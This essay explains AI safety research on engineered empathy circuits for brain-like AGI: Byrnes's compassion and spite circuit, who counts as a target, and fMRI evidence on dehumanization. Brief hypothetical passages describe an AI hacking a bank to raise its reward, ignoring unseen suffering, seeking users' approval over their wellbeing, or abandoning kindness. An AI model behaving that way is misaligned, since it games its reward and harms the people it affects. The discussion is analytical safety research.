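# Who counts as a target of an engineered empathy circuit

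## What an engineered empathy circuit is and why it needs a rule for its targets

An engineered empathy circuit is code that designers would add to an AI's reward function so that the AI responds to how another being seems to feel. The circuit would issue a reward when the other being seems happy and a penalty when it seems to suffer. An AI that learns from these rewards should come to want other beings to be happy. The idea comes from research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human, and nobody has yet built such a circuit into an AGI. Any such circuit needs a rule, innate or learned, for selecting its targets, the beings whose apparent feelings it responds to.

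The proposal concerns brain-like AGI, a hypothetical machine with general human-level ability that learns and chooses by algorithms similar to the brain's. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has written about it at length. He expects it to keep learning for as long as it runs, as people do, and to take its motives from its reward function. The term does not cover everything that people now call AGI, because it describes a kind of algorithm as well as a level of ability. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI announced an "AGI era" when it released its language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but a large language model, however able, is not brain-like AGI.

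A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what is happening as good or bad. It may take up very little of the source code and still determine what the system ends up doing. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It gets better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but would get better at losing if those two numbers were swapped.

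Byrnes thinks brains have something comparable. People don't have to learn that pain is bad or that eating when hungry is good. He calls the circuits behind such reactions innate drives and distinguishes them from desires, which are learned. A person comes to want a nap, or world peace, because the concept was active in their mind shortly before some reward and so became appealing itself. Designers of a brain-like AGI would write its drives but not its desires, which would develop from the drives and the system's experience.

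### The learner and what steers it

Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain accordingly. More than nine tenths of it by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, makes up what he calls the Learning Subsystem. It learns from scratch: early in life its outputs are useless, and experience gradually makes them useful. The remainder, roughly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds the innate drives, along with reflexes that have to work from birth, and it sends the reward signals that train the rest. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms. One of them learns to bury nuts because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

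How much of this is true of real brains is debatable. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, though he thinks much of the disagreement comes from how broadly people define the term. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, sympathetic to his framework, calls it "far from validated in its details". The essay finds some support in work by Fei Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where one would expect evolution to have put a large collection of special-purpose instincts. This evidence is indirect, since a variety of cells could serve many purposes. The essay also points out that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, the framework has little to offer AI safety.

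An engineer could attach a hand-written reward function to a learning algorithm whether or not brains work that way. The neuroscience is needed to support the further claim that human kindness comes from a reward circuit, and that designers could therefore copy it.

### Why copy human social drives

Byrnes argues for copying human social drives into AI partly because he thinks developers would otherwise leave them out. Some drives, perhaps including curiosity, may be necessary for a system to become intelligent. He argues that social drives such as sympathy and guilt are not, because high-functioning sociopaths lack some of the usual ones and still understand the world, do mathematics and carry out elaborate plans. Developers in a hurry would therefore have no technical reason to work out how sympathy operates, and he expects them to use a reward that is easy to code, such as the balance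 of a company's bank account. That reward would work well until the system became clever enough to raise the balance by hacking the bank.

In a later post of the same series, *Two paths forward* (2022), Byrnes proposes two better approaches. Designers could choose a specific goal and try to make the AGI pursue it. Or they could reverse-engineer the drives behind human social and moral feeling, edit them to remove unwanted traits such as the lust for power, and install the result. He is somewhat more hopeful about the second approach because humans sometimes behave altruistically, whereas nature offers no example of a controlled AGI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what brain research might contribute to safer AI, describes the same programme and the high priority Byrnes gives to finding out how built-in circuits produce prosocial behaviour.

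Byrnes argues that developers can't skip the circuitry and raise the machine in a loving family instead. A good upbringing works only on a creature whose innate drives respond to it. He notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, sometimes with terrible injuries as the result.

Byrnes himself raises the weak point of the copying plan. If an AGI were like a human in every respect, its makers could predict its conduct by looking at humans, but it will probably have no human childhood, and the copied drives will be incomplete. Its makers would therefore need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral attitudes, and that theory does not exist. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes also describes the general background of his work as "rock-solid" in his mind and the specific social circuits as much more speculative.

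### Learned concepts carry no labels

Suppose the designers want the circuit to respond only to humans. They can't refer to humans directly in the code, as they could in ordinary software, because a brain-like AGI has no concept of a human until it learns one. They also can't know in advance which of its enormous number of learned patterns will be that concept. Byrnes describes a learned world-model as a set of unlabelled entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". These entries have to be connected to the things they stand for, which Byrnes calls a symbol grounding problem, a term that goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

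The human brain has the same problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes imagines feeling stung when an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that seems to imply he is stupid. He learned who Rita is, what politics is and how a hint works during his lifetime, so his genes cannot have wired the neurons that represent these things to a circuit for wounded pride. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks the right answers, and the source of that signal still has to be explained.

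He thinks crude innate detectors are part of the solution. Mice, for example, appear to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark blob expands overhead, which often means a bird. The circuit doesn't need a learned concept of a bird. Such detectors make mistakes in both directions. One that evolved to detect venomous spiders may fire at a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still.

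Baby geese show how a crude detector might train a more precise one. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a salient object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. In Byrnes's sketch, a rough innate detector for mother-like things supplies the training signal during those hours, and a learned component learns what this particular mother looks like, then stops learning. If the mother is absent, the gosling may fix on a boot or a box, and the same mechanism keeps it attached to that object. Byrnes offers this as a plausible exercise and says that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply.

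Engineers can build better detectors than a gosling's visual system. Software that recognises human speech is already common, and a designer could wire a similar detector directly into the reward function. But a detector of sights and sounds covers only the people who are present. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) shows the problem with another spider example. If the penalty came only from seeing the spider, a person could close their eyes and feel better. An AGI penalised only for visible suffering would likewise learn that suffering out of view brings no penalty, and most of the people its plans affected would be out of view. The rule for targets therefore has to cover the system's thoughts about people, which have no labels.

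The gap is easy to overlook when the proposal takes the form of an equation. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) defines kindness as an intrinsic motivation to maximise the reward of a "target individual". *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) widens this to all known individuals. In slightly simplified notation, the system is to maximise

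$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t} R^{i}_{k}\right]$$

where $R^{i}_{k}$ is the reward that individual $i$ receives at time $k$, the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value, since the system can only estimate what others feel. Both papers acknowledge that it would have to estimate other individuals' reward functions. The set $\mathcal{M}$ needs just as much work. The formula adds up over its members and leaves open what makes something a member, whether a sleeping stranger, a dog or another copy of the AI.

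A rule for targets can fail in two ways. A false negative is a being that should be a target but is not treated as one; Byrnes's example is indifference to the suffering of slaves. A false positive is a thing that should not be a target but is treated as one, as when somebody worries about the suffering of teddy bears. False negatives leave a being with no protection from the circuit, while false positives divert effort and resources from those who could have used them. Both definitions use the word "should", so they depend on a prior view about who matters. That view is easy to supply for slaves and teddy bears but not for insects, on which Byrnes declines to give an opinion.

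### Empathy, sympathy and mentalizing

Psychologists use the words "mentalizing", "empathy" and "sympathy" inconsistently, but the differences between what they refer to matter here. Mentalizing is working out what another being thinks, wants or feels, and a swindler may be very good at it. Empathy, in the narrower sense, is sharing the feeling, so that another person's distress is itself distressing. Sympathy is concern for another person, a wish that things go better for them, which one can have without sharing their feelings. Some authors call mentalizing about feelings "cognitive empathy" and sharing feelings "affective empathy".

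*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) applies that last pair of terms in a simulation. Its artificial agents earn reward for keeping their own internal state in balance, much as an animal keeps itself fed. Agents that could only observe another agent's internal state did not help it. They helped only when the experimenters linked the helper's state to the other agent's, so that the other's need became the helper's too. The outcome is arguably close to built in, since an agent rewarded only for its own balance has little reason to help anyone. Still, it illustrates that improving an AI's understanding of others is not enough to make it care about them.

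Byrnes adds a faster process, which he calls a transient empathetic simulation, in which a person briefly and involuntarily feels something of what another person seems to be feeling. Ordinary empathy can take effort and at least a second or two, and he thinks it inevitably leads towards kindness. The transient simulation signals to the Steering Subsystem only that somebody else is in pain, so the reaction may be compassion or, towards a rival, satisfaction.

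Much of the human evidence on who sets off such reactions comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures nerve activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity by a few seconds. Each reading covers a small block of tissue containing a great many cells. A single reading means little, so researchers compare two conditions, such as viewing photographs of people and viewing photographs of objects, and subtract the average signal in one from the average in the other. The difference, called a contrast, depends on which conditions are compared, because a region equally active in both does not show up. The medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) is usually more active when someone thinks about people than about objects, and researchers often take its activity as a sign of mentalizing. The anterior insula figures in studies of empathy because it responds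 both to one's own pain and disgust and to the sight of other people's pain. But it also responds to many kinds of salient events, so its activity is consistent with empathy without proving it.

Byrnes's compassion and spite circuit is a detailed proposal for how a brain might pick its targets. It can be used to test whether crude detectors and learning could together pick the right targets, and where they would fail. Brain scans of people looking at photographs of the homeless and of drug addicts provide evidence about whether someone in plain view can fail to register as a person. Researchers study responses to pain in one's own group and in other groups to look for a milder failure, in which outsiders count for less. They study rival sports fans to find out whether another person's pain can be rewarding. Experiments in which rats may free a trapped rat can separate what an animal is born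 with from what it picks up from its companions, because experimenters can choose those companions.

Animals, robots and chatbots also test the rule, because they show how readily human empathy extends beyond humans. Engineers have set the rule themselves only in AI systems trained with a form of empathy, and we can ask whom those systems favour. The designer of a brain-like AGI must still decide whether the targets should be humans only or all sentient beings, and whether to remove the setting that makes an enemy's suffering feel good.

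## Byrnes's compassion and spite circuit, and five ways a person can fall outside it

Byrnes's answer to the labelling problem is a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit". It produces a reward or a penalty from four inputs: a signal that one is thinking about another person, an estimate of how that person feels, a setting for friend or enemy, and a measure of how much the encounter matters. Byrnes first published the account in 2024 and revised it in the May 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he still calls a sketch.

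### From a face to somebody else's feeling

The circuit starts with crude innate detectors. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, human detectors respond to faces, gait and voices, and mouse detectors respond to the sight and smell of other mice. Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals have innate ways of mating, fighting or huddling that they reserve for their own species. All the detectors trigger the same signal in the Steering Subsystem, the conspecific flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). In April 2026 Byrnes renamed it the "social attention reflex" to emphasize that it is fast and involuntary, like a startle.

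To cover people who are absent, Byrnes adds a short-term predictor, a small learning algorithm that uses activity in the cortex to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. It then adjusts based on what the Steering Subsystem actually does. After enough meetings with a colleague, Zoe, the predictor learns that certain unlabelled patterns (her name, her voice on the phone, the thought of her) tend to go with the flag, without genes or a programmer having to specify which patterns stand for her. From then on, its prediction can switch on the flag by itself, so the flag comes on when somebody merely mentions Zoe.

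A reader of the post objected that such a predictor would learn far too much. When a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a basement, the bike, the basement and the dim light are all in mind too. Byrnes replied that a detector also draws attention to whatever set it off, so the thought is mostly about the spider. He accepted that the bike does become weak evidence of danger, but said the effect is usually too weak to notice and that a few uneventful encounters with other bikes wipe it out. By the same reasoning, things that regularly appear alongside people would presumably become weak evidence of a person. If so, the learned boundary of who counts is blurry, and its location will differ between learners with different histories.

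The flag shows that a person is in mind but not how that person feels. For that, Byrnes turns to interoception, the sense of one's own bodily state, in which he includes pain and warmth. Normally the cortex's representations of feeling have to match input from the body. When the flag comes on, it cuts attention to that input for a fraction of a second, and the representations settle into whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about Zoe. If she looks tense, the concept of tension becomes active. Another short-term predictor, trained on the observer's own tension, turns this concept into a signal, and because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as information about Zoe.

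This is the transient empathetic simulation. Byrnes warns that even this name may overstate the process, since it requires only an association between how Zoe looks and some concept of a feeling, and the observer need not take her perspective. He also distinguishes the process from the observer's own reaction to her. In one version of his example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss. A predictor that works from sight learns to predict stress for the employee when she approaches, while the predictor that works from concepts of feeling responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed.

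The arrangement depends on when that second predictor learns. Suppose a child has noticed, first in herself, that people smile when pleased. When she sees Zoe smile, the concept of pleasure becomes weakly active and the predictor signals pleasure, although the child feels none. An ordinary learning algorithm would treat this as an error and weaken the connection each time, until it disappeared. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while attention is on one's own bodily state. At other times the brain can use it without changing it. One reader asked whether somebody who saw no human face for months, even in pictures, would still lose the connection. Byrnes doubted that the theory makes a firm prediction, because adults can recall events from decades ago, which suggests that learned concepts mostly stay where they are.

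Under this design, the circuit can respond to what somebody seems to feel, but not directly to what they see or think. The Steering Subsystem has innate signals for pain, temperature and bodily arousal, but it has no concept of a saxophone, so it cannot use the fact that Zoe is looking at one.

A simpler design would use innate detectors for emotional expressions and skip the simulation. Byrnes thinks such detectors are at most a small part of the explanation in humans, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

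### Friend or enemy, and how much it matters

By this stage the Steering Subsystem has a signal that another person seems pleased or displeased. The friend–enemy parameter decides whether that is good news. When it is positive, the other person's pleasure brings a reward and their displeasure a penalty. When it is negative the signs flip, and the result is spite and schadenfreude. At an extreme negative value it produces an urge to attack at once. What sets the parameter is one of the vaguer parts of the account. Byrnes suggests that somebody who brings good things, such as food when one is hungry, drifts towards "friend", and that other innate circuits contribute as well, but in 2025 he described himself as "a bit hazy on the details". (The designer of an AI could try fixing the parameter at a positive value.)

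Friends in this sense may differ in importance. Most people react more strongly to a boss's mood than to a neighbour's, even when both are friends. Byrnes attributes the difference to phasic arousal, a momentary jump in bodily alertness when one recognises somebody. The higher the stakes feel, the larger the jump and the stronger the response.

He sets all this out in words and diagrams. The simplest equation that fits the description is

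$$\text{reward} = C \times A \times F \times P$$

where $C$ is the conspecific flag (1 for on, 0 for off), $A$ is arousal from 0 to 1, $F$ is the friend–enemy parameter from −1 to 1, and $P$ is the pleasure or displeasure that the other person seems to feel, also from −1 to 1. This is a simplification of a verbal account. Byrnes thinks, for instance, that very high arousal can be unpleasant all by itself, which no multiplication would produce, and he suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that suppress each other, not a single dial.

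Still, the formula helps distinguish the failures. In this example, one person is in serious pain, with a true state of −0.8, and only the way the observer registers them varies. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| How the observer registers the sufferer | C | A | F | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an important friend | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| As an unimportant person | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.144 |
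| Not as a person | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 |
| As an enemy | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.40 |
| As a friend who is doing fine | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.09 |

The top row shows sympathy working as intended. The friend's pain is unpleasant for the observer, who therefore has a reason to relieve it. The other rows show four of the five causes of false negatives that Byrnes lists in *Social drives 1*. For an unimportant person, the penalty falls to a fifth, so sympathy is weaker but still present. The circuit doesn't respond to somebody whom the observer doesn't viscerally see as a person. Byrnes's examples are attending to a person's deformities instead of their face, or regarding them as an automaton. In the enemy row, the observer finds the suffering attractive, which is worse than indifference because it gives the observer a motive to prolong it. In the last row, every part of the circuit works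 but the input is wrong, because it tracks how somebody seems to be doing rather than how they are doing.

The remaining cause is inattention. When an observer isn't thinking about the sufferer, the flag is off and the observer feels nothing, just as when the sufferer doesn't register as a person. A reminder may be enough for someone who had forgotten about a famine, but it wouldn't help someone who is already thinking about the victims and sees them as automata.

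Milder failures can also matter when they affect many people. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives* worried about an AGI that excludes nobody but gives steeply less weight to people who are distant in geography or ideology. With the values above, five unimportant people would have to suffer to match one friend, and only if the circuit adds people up, which it may well not do. Another reader pointed out that compassion tends not to grow with the number of victims, and often fades unless one of them becomes vivid. Byrnes replied that news of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the cues that trigger the innate reward. His explanation is plausible for humans, but it describes a problem for a designer whose AI would affect most people at a distance.

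Sympathy is only one of the circuit's effects. Byrnes sorts its rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer. When the person is thinking about something else, a friend triggers Sympathy Reward, which makes the observer want friends to be happy, and an enemy triggers Schadenfreude Reward, which makes the observer want enemies to be unhappy. When the person is thinking about the observer, a friend triggers Approval Reward, which makes the observer want to be liked and admired, and an enemy triggers Provocation Reward, which makes the observer want to pick fights.

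These need no further machinery. Eye contact triggers the flag strongly, and the other person is then very likely thinking about the observer, so any pleasure they feel is probably about the observer. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, whose flag barely responds to people in the background but responds reliably when somebody looks at her or addresses her. She would end up wanting admiration much more than she wanted other people to be well. The choice of triggers therefore affects what the observer wants from people as well as who counts. By the same reasoning, an AI whose flag came on mainly when users addressed it could learn to care mostly about what they thought of it.

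### Why the circuit rewards reclassifying a sufferer

In the worked example, the friend's pain lowers the observer's reward by 0.72. Relieving the pain completely would bring the reward back to zero, and so would looking away, usually with much less effort. Deciding that the friend is fine would raise the reward by 0.81, and coming to see the friend as an enemy would raise it by 1.12, both more than relieving the pain would. The exact figures mean nothing, but the pattern follows from how the circuit works. It penalises the observer for registering suffering, and the observer can stop registering suffering without reducing it.

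Byrnes thinks people do all of these things. The simplest is looking away, literally or otherwise, which he connects with compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that drives some people out of jobs with traumatised clients. People also talk themselves into seeing a sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, and find reasons why somebody in trouble is all right. In *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives*, he describes people as constantly making a subconscious "decision" to empathize with somebody or to shut them out, and says that it depends substantially on which feels better. The psychologists Cameron, Inzlicht and Cunningham (2017) reach a similar view in *Does empathy have limits*, without appealing to a circuit. They argue that the apparent limits of empathy reflect the choices people make when they balance one goal against another, and are not built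 into it. Their paper is an essay, in part a review of Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy*, so it shows that others share the idea more than it proves it.

There are limits to how far a mind can do this. A reader asked why the brain doesn't unlearn whatever leads it to the thought "she feels pain". Byrnes answered that people don't choose their beliefs for the reward. The brain builds its picture of the world by predicting what it will perceive, and somebody who knows that Sally is unhappy basically can't think that she is happy, at least not directly. Motivated reasoning has to work indirectly, mostly by steering attention, so it is easier to avoid thinking about a friend's pain than to misread it.

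Byrnes is puzzled that anybody ever attends to a suffering friend, and he offers several partial explanations. One is Approval Reward, since it is pleasant to imagine oneself as an obviously compassionate person whom others would admire. Another is anxiety, which forces attention onto what one would like to avoid. Love and a general drive to think about and be with other people may also help. All of these lie outside Sympathy Reward, so an AI that received Sympathy Reward alone would have the motive to look away and none of these motives to counteract it. Humans also have practical reasons to keep track of others. In the comment thread *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a reader remarked that ignoring another person's feelings has almost no consequences when that person has almost no power. Humans could be in that position relative to a very capable AGI.

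In theory, the same incentive should produce false positives, since a person could share in more joy by treating happy-looking objects as beings with feelings. Byrnes struggles to think of real cases of this. He thinks anxiety is a likelier cause of false positives. Someone with a gnawing worry that insects suffer on a huge scale may come to believe a story that fits the worry, whether or not the story is true.

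### Sympathy as something the brain would unlearn

Some researchers think a learning brain would have sympathy without any of this. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for this view in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). No animal can try out every situation, so its brain has to learn a model that estimates the reward of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones. Being hugged and seeing someone else hugged involve many of the same concepts, so the reward estimate for one should partly carry over to the other. Even a creature with purely selfish rewards would then take some pleasure in another's comfort. Millidge thinks evolution didn't have to create empathy and often had to restrict it, for example towards rivals and outsiders.

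Byrnes replied with *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), which centers on a comparison of tofu and feta. The two look alike and can both be picked up with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu, since the brain learns from a bite of each to treat them differently. Eating tofu and watching a friend, Ahmed, eat tofu are at least as easy to tell apart, because only the first has a taste and relieves hunger. A model that predicted a reward from Ahmed's lunch would be wrong every time, and every error would correct it. Byrnes grants that a baby who enjoys hugs may briefly enjoy seeing somebody else's hug, but he thinks the effect "doesn't even last five minutes". Learning removes the overlap in motivation but leaves the overlap in concepts, which the transient simulation draws on.

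The obvious counterexample is that adults still cringe when they see somebody punched in the stomach. Byrnes argues that tensing the stomach takes very little effort. It would be worth tensing it needlessly fifty times to be ready for one real punch, so there is little benefit in the brain correcting the mistake. He also notes that he hardly ever sees a real punch, and that he seems quite desensitised to punches on television. He thinks judgements of good and bad are different because the brain devotes vastly more neurons to them and can learn finer distinctions.

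A more serious objection came from a reader who argued that the prediction might keep coming true. Young social animals depend on others, and a child with happy parents is better fed and looked after. Kindness keeps earning good treatment in nearly every later setting, so the brain never has a reason to unlearn it. Byrnes was not persuaded. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started driving without a second thought once he was old enough. People drop many childhood habits as soon as their circumstances change, and he saw no reason for kindness to be an exception. The reader has a point about ordinary human life, where kindness does tend to earn good treatment. But kindness of that sort would last only as long as it was rewarded, and an AGI that no longer needed anything from people would have no reason to keep it up.

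The two sides are closer than the titles of their posts suggest. The same reader proposed that only the potential for empathy arises by default, and that a small addition to the brain's circuitry could then make it last. When Byrnes pressed Millidge on why the errors don't erase the spillover, Millidge suggested that the brain has a mechanism that delivers a real reward or penalty on some of these occasions. Byrnes takes this as a concession that empathy needs an evolved mechanism, and says they should discuss what that mechanism is.

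Byrnes's own candidate, the compassion and spite circuit, depends on generalisation happening before the reward is computed. If it happened only afterwards, the thought of an absent friend in pain would bring no penalty, and the system would learn to stop expecting one, as with the spider and the closed eyes. In the circuit, the thought of the friend activates the short-term predictor, which switches on the flag, and the circuit issues a real penalty. The expectation is correct, so there is no error for the system to learn from. A designer's reward function would therefore need a learned part that recognises people in the system's thoughts and keeps producing rewards and penalties in response.

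### What supports the hypothesis

Byrnes becomes less confident as his account proceeds. He is surest about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors, and he feels "pretty good" about the steps that involve attention and the simulation of feelings. He calls the particular social instincts he derives from those steps, including the compassion and spite circuit, "oversimplified at best". The steps that decide who counts as a friend, and what follows from that, are therefore among the least certain.

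The components have some support in neuroscience. The preprint draws on research about visual detection in the superior colliculus (a structure at the top of the brainstem), learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's control over attention. But nobody has identified neurons for the conspecific flag or the friend–enemy parameter. Byrnes guessed that the flag was in a part of the hypothalamus often involved in social behaviour, and that the parameter was "probably medial hypothalamus somewhere". In April 2026 he withdrew a remark that the flag was more likely to be in the middle of the hypothalamus than at its sides, adding that he was only guessing. In May he rewrote the steps from attention to perceived pleasure to remove what he called "some errors and muddled thinking". Evidence from animal behaviour is also largely inconclusive. Rats help companions they are friendly with, but Byrnes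 points out that they might simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

Much of the pointed criticism has come from readers who tested the circuit against everyday life. One of them, commenting on *Social drives 1*, raised envy of a friend who wins an award, admiration for a rival and pity for a wounded enemy. The pity seems to contradict the circuit, which should make an enemy's pain pleasant. The reader cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 65 per cent of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed somebody close to them, and 31 per cent said they would not. People may not feel or act as they tell an interviewer, but pity for an enemy is a familiar feeling.

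Byrnes answered that the parameter belongs to a way of thinking about a person at a given moment, and that it can flip within a second or two. He would expect it to switch from enemy to friend halfway through a sentence that first condemns Genghis Khan's killings and then admires his leadership. He attributes envy to frustration at not having something one badly wants, which isn't specifically social. These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because if the parameter can change that fast, almost any reaction to an enemy is compatible with the theory. The reader made this complaint: "it feels like you are adding more gears to your model". Byrnes acknowledged the danger of fitting the story to the facts afterwards, and said that much of his reply had been low-confidence brainstorming.

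The reader suggested prompting volunteers to think alternately of a person's admirable and blameworthy sides while recording the small facial muscles that move in smiling and frowning. If friend and enemy exclude each other, the two sets of muscles should rarely be active together. Byrnes didn't expect much from this test. Nobody would know what the volunteers were thinking, and the link between facial muscles and the supposed parameter is unknown, so he could explain either result. He had the same doubts about psychological experiments on the circuit in general. He favours anatomical tests, in which researchers would locate the brainstem's face detector, follow its connections and study each target as a candidate for the flag. A complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain would also help, and he thinks one could exist within years.

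## Brain scans of people viewing the homeless and drug addicts, and the dispute over dehumanization

Byrnes's circuit implies that someone can look straight at a suffering person and feel nothing if the conspecific flag stays off. The best-known evidence for anything like this is a brain-scanning experiment at Princeton University. In *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, Harris and Fiske (2006) reported that photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not produce the usual response in the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), and suggested that viewers may not see such people as fully human. If that is right, it is a problem for a designer who relies on crude detectors. The people in the photographs were in plain view, so any detector of human bodies should have picked them up, and something the viewers had learned would have to have overridden its output.

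### Ten students and 48 photographs

The experiment grew out of the stereotype content model, which Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. According to the model, people judge a social group by whether it seems to mean them well (warmth) and whether it seems able to act on its intentions (competence), and each of the four combinations evokes a different emotion. Groups that seem both warm and competent, such as the middle class, evoke pride. Rich people seem competent but cold and evoke envy, while elderly people seem warm but incompetent and evoke pity. Groups that seem to lack both qualities evoke disgust. Harris and Fiske were particularly interested in disgust because people feel it towards things as well as people.

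The researchers had 254 undergraduates rate 80 photographs, then kept 48, covering eight social groups, each of which evoked one of the four emotions more than the others. Ten students then lay in the scanner, looked at each photograph for six seconds and chose the emotion it made them feel. The students picked the expected emotion far more often than the 25 per cent that guessing would give, from 52 per cent for envy to 83 per cent for pity, with disgust at 64 per cent.

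Harris and Fiske compared the students' brain activity while they looked at each kind of photograph with their activity while they looked at a plain cross. In the table, a t value is the size of a response relative to how much it varied between students, and the effect size (partial eta squared) runs from 0 to 1. The "shared area" is the part of the mPFC that the pride, envy and pity photographs all activated.

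| Emotion | Groups shown | Warmth | Competence | mPFC response (t) | Highest t in shared area | Effect size there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes | High | High | 3.48 | 3.96 | .47 |
| Envy | Rich people, business professionals | Low | High | 4.89 | 4.27 | .50 |
| Pity | Elderly people, disabled people | High | Low | 4.40 | 3.55 | .41 |
| Disgust | Homeless people, drug addicts | Low | Low | Below threshold | 2.79 | .30 |

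The mPFC response to the disgust photographs was reduced, but the last two columns show that it was not absent. With ten participants, a two-sided test needs a t of about 3.25 to pass the strict threshold that Harris and Fiske used (p < 0.01) and about 2.26 to pass the more common one (p < 0.05). The disgust response passes only the more common threshold. The comparison was also somewhat biased against the disgust photographs, because the shared area was defined as the place where the other three categories had produced strong responses.

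Harris and Fiske used both kinds of wording in their discussion, and later writers have tended to repeat the stronger one. A news item in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, quoted their phrase "the absence of the typical neural signature for social cognition". A later paper on punishment, *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, describes the finding as no effect on mPFC activation.

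A category that misses a threshold may not differ reliably from three that pass it, so the categories have to be compared directly. Harris and Fiske compared each one with the average of the other three. The disgust groups did not produce more mPFC activity than the rest, but neither did the pity groups, and nobody concluded that the students saw elderly people as less than human. Harris and Fiske respond in a footnote that the pity groups had passed the test against the cross, while the disgust groups failed both tests and had the smallest response in the shared area. They call the contrasts for disgust and pity significant in the footnote, but in the main text they report only that no activity for the disgust groups passed the threshold, which makes it hard to tell how firmly the experiment established a reduction.

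The disgust photographs also activated the left insula (t = 6.69) and the right amygdala (t = 3.72), which Harris and Fiske took as signs of disgust and fear. The other photographs activated the same areas when compared with the cross. In the direct comparison between groups, only the disgust groups stood out in the amygdala, while both the disgust and envied groups stood out in the insula.

Another twelve students looked at objects chosen to evoke the same emotions, including a space shuttle, a collapsed building and an overflowing toilet. Activity in the mPFC stayed below threshold for all the objects except the envied ones, a sports car and a stack of money, which produced a small response. The students said the money made them think of a wealthy person, whom they envied. This suggests that the mPFC responds to thoughts about people, even people who are not in the picture. But different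 students viewed the people and the objects, so the study could not show that anyone's brain responded to a homeless man in the same way as to a disgusting object.

### What a weak response in the mPFC means

Even if the reduction is real, Harris and Fiske had to infer a state of mind from a brain response, a step that neuroscientists call reverse inference. In earlier experiments, researchers had worked in the other direction, asking volunteers to think about people and observing that the mPFC became active. It doesn't follow that weak activity means a volunteer has stopped thinking about somebody as a person, because other things might weaken it too.

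Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on those other causes. Let $D$ mean that the viewer is giving less thought than usual to the person's mind, and $L$ that the mPFC response is low. Then

$$P(D \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(L \mid D)\,P(D) + P(L \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

In an invented example, $D$ has a 50 per cent probability before the scan, and the response is low 80 per cent of the time when $D$ is true. If other causes lower the response only 10 per cent of the time when $D$ is false, a low response raises the probability of $D$ to 89 per cent. If they lower it 60 per cent of the time, a low response raises the probability only to 57 per cent.

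One likely cause of this sort is similarity. The mPFC tends to respond more when people consider somebody like themselves, and Princeton undergraduates presumably felt they had little in common with drug addicts. Harris and Fiske recognised the problem and called for research that would separate similarity from dehumanization. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) tried to do so in *Denying Humanity* with a more direct measure of dehumanization, the "Ascent of Man" scale that Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced in 2015. Respondents see a row of silhouettes from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human and mark how "evolved" they consider a group. Most probably mean this metaphorically, as a way of saying that the group is uncivilised or immoral. Even so, the ratings predict support for torture and reluctance to help civilian victims of violence. They also predict hostile attitudes, even after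 researchers control for how much respondents like the group.

Bruneau and colleagues scanned 24 adults from the Boston area while they rated ten targets, including Americans, surgeons, Muslims, homeless people, puppies and rats. Participants used this humanness scale and three others, for how much they liked the target, how similar it was to them, and how varied its members were. Liking and humanness ratings differed most clearly for puppies, which participants rated 6.4 out of 20 for humanness and 15.5 for liking. They rated homeless people 15.8 for humanness and 10.0 for liking.

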